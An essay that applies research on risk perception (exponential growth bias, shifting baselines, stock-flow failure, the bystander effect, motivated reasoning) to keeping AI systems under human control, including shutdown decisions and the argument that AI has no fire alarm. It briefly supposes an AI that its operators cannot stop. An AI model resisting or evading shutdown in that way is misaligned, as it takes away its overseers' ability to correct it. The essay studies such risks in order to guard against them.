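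In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic compared how different groups ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts in risk assessment ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first. The experts' judgements followed the number of deaths each year fairly closely, while the public's also reflected dread. The public's judgements can still be rational, because a technology that rarely kills anyone might kill many people at once, and a yearly average doesn't show this risk.

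A driver expects to be able to brake or swerve if something goes wrong, but an airline passenger can only wait. The driver is right that she has more control over her own risk, but flying is much safer per mile, so she may accept a larger danger because she can imagine escaping it. Slovic's surveys cannot show how much of this acceptance comes from perceived control, because they recorded people's ratings without changing how much control people had. Some people may call a hazard controllable because they already think it is safe.

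AI is hard to place on these dimensions because the word covers such different systems. A chatbot answers when its user types and stops when the user closes the window, so it feels familiar and controllable. An AI system that ran an electricity grid and couldn't be stopped by its operators would score high on both dread and unknown risk. People whose idea of AI comes from chatbots may therefore underestimate the danger of a system like the second, and people who think first of runaway machines may be too afraid of chatbots.

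### The off switch

People can rely on an off switch to control an AI only if the switch works, they know when to use it, and they can cope with the consequences of using it. Switching off a chatbot is so easy that it is natural to think people could switch off any AI. Mueller, for instance, counts the off switch among his reasons for thinking that AI is under human control.

People can find a switch reassuring whether or not it works. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Patients with a dial that supposedly reduced the gas panicked less, although the dial did nothing. The false reassurance helped the patients, but an operator may take the same comfort from an untested shutdown procedure. An effective shutdown has to reach every place where the system is running or has changed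 something. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, shutting down OpenAI's own computers would not by itself have repaired Hugging Face's systems. Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, a log of a shutdown command shows only that the command was sent, so someone also has to check that the system has stopped.

Operators also have to know when to act. Those at Three Mile Island could have closed a working backup valve at any time, but they did not know they needed to. They also cut back the emergency cooling water, because a gauge led them to believe the system had too much water when it had too little. An AI system's operators could similarly shut down a monitoring program that was raising correct alarms and leave the faulty system running.

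Shutting a system down can do more harm as people come to depend on it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that companies will hand more decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, and that people will lose the skills to take the work back. They compare the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Similarly, if an army depended on automated defences, switching them off could leave the country exposed to attack.

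This is a forecast, and it applies better to a whole economy than to a single product. A company that finds a fault in one model may be able to restore the previous version within hours. Organisations could also keep staff and older software ready, just as hospitals that depend on electricity keep generators. But these backups cost money every year, and competition would tempt companies to cut them.

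An operator also needs more evidence to justify a shutdown when it costs more. Suppose the operator thinks the system is malfunctioning with probability *p*, that a malfunction would cause harm *H* if it continued, and that shutting down would cost *C* and prevent all of that harm. Shutting down is worthwhile on average if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*H*. If the harm would be $100 million and a shutdown costs $1 million, a suspicion of just over 1 per cent is enough. If growing dependence on the system raises the cost to $50 million, the operator should wait until a malfunction is more likely than not. By then it may be too late to prevent all the harm, which makes shutting down even less worthwhile. If most of the harm would fall on other people, an operator who counts only his own losses will wait even longer.

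## Misjudging gradual, accelerating and delayed change

An operator deciding whether to shut down a system has to judge how fast things are getting worse and how much time is left. People often misjudge both. They get used to slow change, underestimate compounding change, and overestimate how much time they have when effects are delayed.

### Getting used to slow change

The usual illustration of failing to notice gradual change is a frog that would jump out of boiling water but stays in a pan of cool water that is heated slowly until the frog dies. The story is false. Baird (2012), in *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety*, explains that a frog tries to leave when the water becomes uncomfortably hot, however slowly the temperature rises, and that a frog dropped into boiling water dies before it can jump. The zoologist Victor Hutchison calls the story an urban myth in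 Philstar's *Are People Like Frogs?* (2007).

People may fail to notice gradual change because their standard of what is normal shifts along with it. This is called a shifting baseline. In 1995, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists measured decline from the stocks they had known at the start of their careers, so nobody noticed how much had already been lost.

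*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly people adjust their sense of normal weather. The researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Temperatures had changed more in some places and seasons than in others since then, so the researchers could test whether people commented less on unusual temperatures after several years of them.

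People commented less on unusual weather as it became familiar. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the old average prompted extra posts at first, but not after more than five years of such weeks. Hot, humid weeks seemed to become unremarkable even sooner, although that estimate is less precise. The pattern suggests that people compare the weather with what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

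A moving standard of this kind can hide a large change. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year and its residents compare each year with the weather of about four years before. After 60 years the town will be 3°C warmer, but each year will have seemed only 0.2°C warmer than normal, a difference that ordinary year-to-year variation easily hides. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions, an average of 26 per cent of years this century were cooler than people would expect.

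People might stop commenting on heat because they have adapted to it, for example by buying air conditioners. To check, the researchers measured how positive or negative people's language was in posts unrelated to weather. Unusual temperatures still made the language more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had apparently stopped being surprised by the temperatures but were no more comfortable.

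This is good evidence about what people remark on, but someone who no longer posts about the heat may still believe that the climate is changing. Moore and colleagues accept that the link between posting and belief is not straightforward. They also studied only average temperatures, and people may remember floods or wildfires for longer. People can also judge change against records instead of memory. The instruments on Mauna Loa record carbon dioxide on the same scale as in 1958, so anyone who consults the record can see the whole rise, although an organisation using it may still let the level it considers acceptable drift.

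### Showing slow change as yes or no

The format of a record also affects how much change people see in it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues had 799 Americans read about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that both showed an equally strong trend.

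People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by psychologists' standards. People who saw only the lake graph also thought the town's temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperatures did. The difference in ratings appeared again in a replication with 440 people, in an experiment that added a trend line to the temperature graph, and in one that used real records from five lakes, where the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

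Liu and colleagues think yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. In a follow-up study with 398 people, 73 per cent of those who saw a graph of whether a lake froze each winter thought it contained an abrupt change, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw a graph of temperatures. The researchers had generated both kinds of data with a steady trend and no abrupt change. People who thought they saw one also rated the effect of climate change as greater.

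To explain the illusion, the researchers built a statistical model that assumes a series changes abruptly at some point and calculates the probability that each year was the turning point. In temperature data, the model can treat a mild winter as ordinary scatter around an unchanged average. A lake either freezes or doesn't, so when freezing becomes rarer, the model assigns a higher probability to a change in the underlying rate. When the researchers set the model to assume less scatter in the temperatures, it found sharper breaks there too. The illusion may therefore come from the form of the data as well as from any weakness in human reasoning.

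Emotion may also play a part, since losing a skating lake is sadder than a temperature rise of a few degrees. When the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with temperature labels, the effect shrank somewhat for weak trends but changed little for clear ones.

The ratings have no correct value, so the experiments cannot show which group judged the town's climate more accurately. The technique also works partly by making people see a jump that never happened. That may help correct complacency about a serious trend, but it could just as easily cause a false alarm about a harmless one. People who monitor a system with a yes-or-no measure therefore need a good reason for where they set the cutoff, preferably one they settled on in advance.

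### Underestimating compounding growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in each period, so the amount it adds keeps getting larger. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to judge such growth as if it followed a straight line. Suppose something doubles every four months and has just gone from 1 to 2. Someone who expects it to keep adding 1 every four months will forecast 5 a year later, but it will double three more times, to 4, 8 and then 16.

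In March 2020, confirmed coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. On average, people underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7 per cent, guessing too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They knew that the outbreak had become large but not how quickly it had grown, so they would have had trouble seeing how large it would soon be.

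The researchers then tried two corrections. In one study, some participants read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. In another, all participants were told the doubling time and forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead, but some first made four intermediate forecasts, three days apart. Their final forecasts were 173 per cent higher than those of participants who made only the 15-day forecast. Both corrections also raised support for social distancing.

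*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) repeated the step-by-step study with 124 German students in November 2020, after months of news about exponential growth. The students who got help made forecasts 142 per cent higher than the others. They were also more willing to accept limits on meeting other people, but the help had no significant effect on their support for restaurant closures, compulsory masks or partly online teaching. Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10 to 15 per cent of the American participants had answered carelessly, which would have pushed up the average forecast. The bias is well established, but how far correcting it changes people's minds about policy is less certain.

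The wording of a growth figure also matters. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 people, nearly all students of subjects such as law and medicine at Swiss universities, about a country with 974 cases of a disease. One group was told the daily growth rate and the other the equivalent doubling time. Both had to answer by intuition, without a calculator.

| Estimate after 30 days | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rate | Median answer, given doubling time |
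|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases, fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing fast growth to slow | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

One model of the bias, by the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff, treats a person's forecast as a mixture of the true curve and a straight line:

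forecast = *α* × (exponential forecast) + (1 − *α*) × (straight-line forecast)

Someone with an *α* of 1 forecasts accurately, and someone with an *α* of 0 projects a straight line. For fast growth, a straight line from 974 cases gives 974 × (1 + 30 × 0.26), or about 8,600 cases, while the true curve gives about 999,000. A forecast of 15,000 implies an *α* of less than 0.01. For slow growth, the median answer implies an *α* of about 0.15. So the students came closest to straight-line thinking when growth was fastest and the error mattered most.

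The last row of the table matters most for control, because officials usually have to decide whether slowing something down is worth the cost. An official who shared the median student's intuition would expect a measure that prevents nearly a million cases to prevent only 8,600, and might reject it as too expensive. Most students in both groups also gave a lower estimate of the benefit than their own answers to the first two questions implied.

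Participants showed the bias despite knowing about it. More than four in five thought that most others had guessed too low. Schonger and Sele suggest replacing intuition with a calculation, such as dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate to get the approximate doubling time. At 9 per cent a day, that gives eight days.

### AI task horizons and curves that bend

Some measures of AI have grown about as fast as in the four-month example. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. It calls this length the model's 50 per cent time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later, so the horizon doubled about every 3.7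 months.

A straight line through those two points would have put the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, at about six and a half hours in February 2026. Steady doubling would have put it at about eight and a half. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, so both forecasts were well below it, with the straight line further off. Measurement error may explain some of the gap.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date. METR's January figures gave about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over two years, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 13, 48 and 295. A 12-hour horizon would grow to tasks that take a person about four working weeks at the slowest rate and more than a year and a half at the fastest. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

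The measure has also become harder to use. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling problem, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nobody can yet tell from this measure whether the growth has continued, sped up or begun to slow.

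All growth eventually slows when it runs short of something it needs, and extending an accelerating curve past that point is as much an error as drawing a straight line. A quantity that nearly doubles every four months at first but cannot exceed 20 might measure 1.0, 1.9, 3.5, 5.9 and 9.1 at four-month intervals, where unlimited doubling would give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The first two readings are almost the same in both cases, but a year after the fifth, the limited quantity has reached 17 and the unlimited one 128.

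In one of the pandemic experiments, correctly extrapolating exponential growth would have produced a badly wrong forecast. Jäckle and Ettensperger told their students that the United States had 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March 2020 and 50,000 on 25 March, and asked them to estimate the number on 9 April. At that rate, infections would double five more times and reach 1.6 million, which is the answer a student with no exponential growth bias would have given. That answer would have been more than a million too high, because growth slowed as people stayed at home and the country had fewer than half a million confirmed cases that day.

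Schonger and Sele warn against assuming that all growth is either linear or exponential, or that exponential growth is always fast. Exponential growth can look slow for a long time, and fast growth can follow other curves. People need to know what drives the growth and what could limit it to judge which curve applies. For AI, those limits might include computing power, money or suitable training data, and researchers disagree about how soon any of them will matter.

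The scale of a chart can lead people to forecast growth that is too low or too high. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed 95 students the same made-up infection figures on one of two scales. Students' forecasts were too low on an ordinary scale, where equal distances mean equal amounts, and too high on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal multiples. With the logarithmic scale, 96 per cent correctly chose which of two countries a third would follow, compared with 60 per cent with the ordinary scale. But only 42 per cent could correctly read a single value from the logarithmic scale, compared with 86 per cent from the ordinary one. Someone who sees AI progress only on a logarithmic chart may therefore grasp the trend and still misjudge the amounts.

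### Accumulation and the bathtub

Even when growth is steady, people misjudge how a quantity builds up from what flows in and what flows out. This error is called stock-flow failure. In the standard example of a bathtub, the water in the tub is the stock, and the water running in from the tap or out through the drain is the flow.

Suppose a tub holds 150 litres and contains 100. The tap adds 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 5, so the water rises by 5 litres a minute and the tub will overflow in ten minutes. If someone turns the tap down to 7 litres a minute, they cut the inflow by 30 per cent, but the water still rises by 2 litres a minute. The water stops rising only when the inflow drops to 5 litres a minute, and the level falls only if the inflow drops further.

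In *Understanding public complacency about climate change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) told graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that people were emitting carbon dioxide about twice as fast as natural processes removed it. They then asked the students to sketch the emissions that would let the amount in the atmosphere level off. Most thought it could level off while emissions stayed above removals, which is like expecting a bathtub to stop filling while more water runs in than out. Someone who believes this will think that holding emissions steady is enough, and that there is no harm in waiting to see how bad the warming gets.

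*Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2009) found the same error in a simpler setting. Participants saw a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a department store each minute, and were asked when the store held the most people. The answer is the moment when departures overtake arrivals, since the store is still filling until then. Many people instead chose the moment when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. The researchers call this the correlation heuristic, because people expect a stock to rise and fall with its flows. Simpler graphs, familiar settings and extra motivation did not remove the error.

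A puzzle on paper may exaggerate the problem, because a person filling a real bath can watch the water rise. But nobody can see carbon dioxide building up, and whoever monitors the total may not control the flow.

### When a missed trend becomes a loss of control

People can fail to notice a trend in a system they still control. The booksellers missed a runaway price for weeks, but when one of them looked, he corrected it within a day. Similarly, a longer task horizon is evidence that a model can do more, but not that its developers can no longer stop it. People can also see a trend clearly but wrongly assume they could change it.

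Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022), in *Tipping points ahead?*, found some evidence that people judge how abruptly the climate will change separately from whether the consequences can be controlled. They showed some participants a forecast in which warming accelerated past certain thresholds, and others a forecast of steady warming. Those who saw the accelerating forecast thought abrupt climate changes more likely, but they did not think the consequences less controllable or more catastrophic, or rate the overall risk higher. Both forecasts assumed that emissions would continue unchanged, so participants could reasonably have concluded that people could still change the outcome.

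Delay connects the two mistakes. Suppose the tap in the earlier example is stiff, so closing it reduces the flow by only 1 litre a minute each minute. After someone starts to close it, the inflow takes five minutes to match the drain, and another 12.5 litres collect in the tub during that time, so they have to start before the water reaches 137.5 litres. At 140 litres the tub still looks safe, with room for 10 more, and the tap still works, but closing it can no longer prevent an overflow. If someone knows, or could easily check, how slowly the tap closes, then believing they have control because the tub isn't full and the tap turns is a recognition failure.

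Delay is more dangerous when growth compounds. If new infections double every three days and people go to hospital nine days after catching the disease, daily infections have doubled three times since today's patients caught it. Even if all transmission stopped today, daily admissions would rise eightfold before they began to fall. A health minister who waits until the hospitals are nearly full will therefore be too late to stop them overflowing, however strict the measures.

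Russell's earlier transition in AI has the same structure. It occurs when the research needed to control a system would take longer than the time left. Any safeguard that takes a year to build faces the same problem. If the task horizon doubles every four months, a safeguard designed for today's models will be finished when models can handle tasks eight times as long. Whether it is still useful then depends on the safeguard. A rule limiting which computers a model may reach might work just as well on longer tasks, but a human check of every step would take far more work.

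Delay can also cause false alarms. In the hospital example, the outbreak is under control from the first day because transmission has stopped, yet admissions keep rising for nine more days. Someone who watched only admissions would conclude that the measure had failed, and might abandon it or add harsher, unnecessary ones. People need an indicator that responds sooner, such as the number of new infections, to tell whether a correction is failing or has not had time to work.

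## Taking reassurance from others and avoiding unwelcome conclusions

People seldom judge a warning sign without looking at how others are reacting. This is usually sensible, because the others may know more, but it fails when everyone is waiting for someone else to look worried. People may also have their own reasons for not wanting to find a danger.

### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had male Columbia University students fill in questionnaires in a small room while smoke came through a wall vent. The researchers stopped the experiment if nobody had reported the smoke after six minutes.

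| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

Five of the eight groups of three students kept quiet, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had behaved like the students who were alone, all three would have kept quiet less than 2 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). With so few groups the exact rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

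Most of the students who stayed in their seats said afterwards that they had not thought there was a fire. Some thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

### How a calm room misleads

One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group has private doubts but takes the others' calm as a sign that they have none. A student notices the smoke and isn't sure what it is. He doesn't want to look frightened over nothing, so he keeps a straight face and glances at the other two. They are doing the same, so they look unconcerned. He concludes that they have judged the smoke harmless and goes on writing. His apparent calm reassures them in turn.

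His reasoning can be sound except for one assumption. Suppose he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of fire. He assumes that another person would look calm 90 per cent of the time if the smoke were harmless, but only 20 per cent of the time if it came from a fire. After seeing two calm faces, he should lower his estimate to about 2 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.2²) / (0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.02

But if the others are hiding their doubts as he is, they will look calm 90 per cent of the time whether or not there is a fire. Their calm appearance is then not evidence either way, so his estimate should stay at 30 per cent.

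Embarrassment may not be needed to explain why people fail to respond to the smoke. According to Grace (2021), Latané and Darley preferred a simpler explanation, that people fail to see something as dangerous when those around them are relaxed. People in a group may also leave it to somebody else to respond. A student who is persuaded by the others' calm that the smoke is steam has failed to recognise the danger, whereas one who still suspects a fire but stays to avoid looking foolish has recognised it and not acted.

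Researchers usually measure pluralistic ignorance by asking people for their own view and for their estimate of other people's views, as *I Want to but I Won't* did for attitudes to paternity leave in Japan. The method depends on honest answers, and *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that people who hide an opinion from their neighbours may be reluctant to reveal it to anyone. Researchers could apply the method to an AI company by asking staff anonymously how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are. If most were worried and most thought their colleagues were not, that would be good evidence of pluralistic ignorance. Calm behaviour in the office would not be good evidence on its own, because the staff might really be unworried.

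The error can affect whole countries. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) reports a study of 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people tended to underestimate how many of their fellow citizens shared the majority's concern about the climate. The underestimate ranged from 7.5 per cent in Indonesia to 20.8 per cent in Brazil. Telling people the true figure had little effect, though it may have made them slightly more willing to voice their own opinion, so correcting the mistake may not be enough to make people act.

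People don't always assume that agreement is sincere. In an experiment in *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (2025), participants predicted how members of a group would vote between two designs after hearing someone else's choice. Participants expected the members to vote publicly for a design they privately thought was wrong when that person was popular, but not when the person was anonymous. An outsider might similarly discount the agreement in a meeting where the director spoke first. In the smoke-filled room, nobody spoke first, and the students had no obvious reason to distrust the others' calm.

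### When bystanders do act

Later research has confirmed that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, but the effect is modest. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise those faster.

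The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment by Peter Fischer in which a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6 per cent of those who had company. When he was large and the danger was plain, 44 per cent of those who were alone and 40 per cent of those who had company went to help.

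Evidence from real conflicts is more encouraging. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts, from heated arguments to serious violence, in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town. In 90.9 per cent of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim, and help was more likely when more bystanders were present.

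Each person could still be less willing to help in a crowd. The conflicts had about 16 bystanders on average. If each had only a 15 per cent chance of stepping in, independently of the rest, at least one would do so 93 per cent of the time. Friendship may also have raised the rate of intervention, because Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, including any friends who were with the opponents.

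In the smoke-filled room, though, a group was less likely to respond than a single person. The main difference is probably that a fight is easy to recognise, while smoke from a vent might be steam. Other people's calm is therefore most misleading when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is when a system goes out of control without a visible accident.

### The argument that AI has no fire alarm

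In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the smoke experiment to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Some researchers had suggested that AGI was too far off for useful work on its dangers yet. Yudkowsky thinks they are waiting for an event that will make it clear to everyone that it is time to start, and he argues that no such event will come.

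He begins by noting that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false, yet people who would sit through smoke will leave when they hear an alarm. He explains that an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody will look foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that AI has no equivalent of a fire alarm, partly because even leading experts often cannot tell when a breakthrough is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Researchers outside the leading project know less than those inside it. They also tend to judge how far away an advance is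 by how hard it would be with their present tools, but those tools can improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimated that, when he wrote, one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

People can also explain away any milestone. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned less about progress towards AGI than about chess, which turned out to need less general intelligence than many had supposed. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a more serious sign because its methods were more general, but he expected others to say that Go had turned out to be easy too.

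He suspects that much expert confidence is a social performance. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers. Those asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50 per cent chance of it within 44 years, while those asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation* gave the same chance within 121 years.

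A LessWrong reader suggested a less damning explanation for the survey results. The second group of researchers had first estimated dates for several specific occupations, and may have given a later final date to be consistent with those estimates. Either way, answers that depend so much on the question are a poor reason for an outsider to feel reassured or alarmed.

Yudkowsky chose his historical examples because the experts were wrong, and he accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. His argument therefore supports being very unsure when AGI will arrive, not believing that it is close. If he is right that no clear signal will come, people have to decide while unsure. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his warning that those who wait will at best act too late to help much.

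One claim in the essay has since been partly tested. Yudkowsky wrote that some researchers would not believe AGI was imminent until an AI seemed smart in conversation, and that such an AI would already be AGI. A later reader replied that ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation, and asked whether it was AGI or the impression was wrong. AI had reached the milestone and people kept arguing, as Yudkowsky had predicted for milestones in general, but many of them did not accept that an AI that converses well must be AGI.

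### Concern without an alarm

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who also led the survey, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger, but doubts that alarms would solve the problem. Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which participants sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. These demonstrations show that an alarm does not always make it socially safe to leave, but not how often people ignore alarms.

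Grace thinks people usually come to take a danger seriously gradually and messily. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for the next person. People did not need a single dramatic event to accept that the Earth is round. On this view, pluralistic ignorance delays a response without preventing it, and the sensible remedy is to make worry less embarrassing. Grace suggests that an alarm is useful partly because it is relatively objective, so a cautious person can point to it instead of having to defend their own fear.

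Her account fits ordinary public concern better than Yudkowsky's, because people do act on many risks that have no alarm. But she concedes that the process is not obviously adequate for AI. Gradual persuasion works if the danger leaves enough time for it, but there may not be enough time if growth is compounding or a safeguard takes years to build.

The problem can also remain after open discussion has shown people that others share their worry. If Amodei and Hassabis both want to stop, as Russell reports, they need an agreement that would let each stop without losing to the other, rather than an alarm to show each that the other is worried.

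### Refusing to look

Other people's calm matters less to someone who does not want to know about a danger. Motivated reasoning is hard to prove, because a person whose motives lead them to ignore a danger may act just like a person who has never heard of it. Even proof of motivated reasoning would not show whether the danger is real.

The simplest way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion is to avoid the information that might lead to it. Economists call this the ostrich effect, after the myth that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi (2009) found that investors looked at their portfolios less often when the market had fallen. Knowing little about their finances would not explain this pattern, though some may have looked less because they had no plans to trade.

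A study of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, gives stronger evidence. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) studied people who knew that they might carry the gene and that a test could tell them for certain at little cost. Few took the test before they had symptoms, and those who did not tended to plan their lives as if they were healthy. Since there is no cure, they may have had good reason to decline the test, but that would not justify planning as if the result had been negative.

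One can tell avoidance from ignorance by offering people free and useful information and seeing whether they refuse it more often when they expect bad news. An AI developer would fit this pattern if it turned down a free outside test of a model after worrying early results, but not if it had never heard of the test.

### Defending one's group

People may also look at the evidence and interpret it in the way that suits their side. *Motivated Attention in Climate Change Perception and Action* (Luo and Zhao, 2019) describes a classic study of a rough football game between Princeton and Dartmouth. Students from the two universities watched the same game but disagreed about how many fouls each team had committed and who had started the trouble.

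In a survey of 1,540 American adults, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues (2012) found that people who knew more science and were better with numbers were the most divided along cultural lines about the risk of climate change. If people dismissed the risk because they did not understand the science, this group should have agreed more. Kahan attributes the division to identity-protective reasoning. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person the respect of friends and colleagues, so people use their abilities to defend what their group believes.

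The survey does not prove this, because well-informed people on each side might have learned from different sources and reasoned honestly from what they read. A later experiment by Kahan's team avoided that problem by giving everyone the same table of numbers. When the table described a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were better than others at working out whether the cream helped. When it described a ban on carrying concealed handguns, they were better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. A lack of skill alone would lead to the same mistake about both. Replications have had mixed results on whether people who are better with numbers show more of this bias.

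Luo and Zhao tested whether people's politics affect where they look on a graph. They showed 207 Canadian students a graph of global temperature since 1880, which was fairly flat in the middle of the twentieth century and rose steeply at the end. Half saw it labelled as temperature, and half saw it without the label. The researchers tracked the students' eye movements and then asked them to estimate the average change.

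Among students who knew the graph showed temperature, liberals tended to give slightly higher estimates than conservatives, though the result just missed statistical significance. When the graph was unlabelled, politics made no difference. Students who looked longer at the steep part gave higher estimates. But the theory depends on a link between students' politics and where they looked, and that link was too weak to distinguish from chance. It did not appear at all in a second experiment with 177 Americans, who uncovered the graph a little at a time with a mouse.

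In a third experiment, Luo and Zhao coloured one part of the curve red to draw attention to it, then asked people to sign a climate petition.

| Part coloured red | Liberals who signed | Conservatives who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Steep rise | 34 of 60 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Flat stretch | 19 of 42 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

Luo and Zhao conclude that drawing attention to the stronger evidence encouraged liberals and discouraged conservatives. That would matter a lot to anyone trying to warn a sceptical audience, but the evidence that it discouraged conservatives is a difference of three signatures. The experiments give reasonable evidence that people who attend to different parts of a graph form different impressions, but do not establish that political loyalty directs people's attention.

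This motive could distort people's judgment on either side of the argument about AI. Someone whose friends all think fears of AI are silly risks losing their respect by taking those fears seriously, and a member of a community that expects catastrophe risks losing its respect by doubting that catastrophe will come.

### Protecting an income or a life's work

A researcher who has spent twenty years on a technology has a lot to lose by deciding that it is dangerous. Yudkowsky mentions a milder version, in which people find it comfortable to believe that nothing useful can be done about AI safety yet because this frees them to work on something more interesting to them. Commercial pressure can also change what an organisation treats as a warning, but a personal stake can affect someone's judgement without any pressure from above.

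Observing that people who profit from AI worry less about it doesn't show that profit biases their judgment. They may know more than their critics, or they may have joined the industry because they were already unworried. A convincing test would give people the same evidence and assign their financial stakes at random.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of students play the two sides of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and negotiate a settlement. When the students knew their side before reading the evidence, 28 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. The students also predicted what the judge had awarded. Although they earned money for accuracy, the two sides' predictions were further apart when they had known their side from the start. Everyone read the same documents, so a lack of information cannot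 explain the difference. The students seem to have taken in the evidence differently when they already had something to gain from it.

The stakes in that experiment were small and lasted an afternoon. A career in AI is a much larger stake, but it also brings knowledge, so it is hard to infer how biased developers are. Researchers whose funding depends on AI being dangerous have a stake in concluding that it is dangerous.

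### Trusting that somebody is in charge

People may believe a system is under control because the alternative is frightening. Aaron Kay and colleagues (2008) proposed that people who feel little control over their own lives compensate by putting more faith in an outside power that keeps order, such as God or the government. They called this compensatory control. In their experiments, people who had been thinking about a lack of personal control expressed more belief in a controlling God or defended their political system more strongly.

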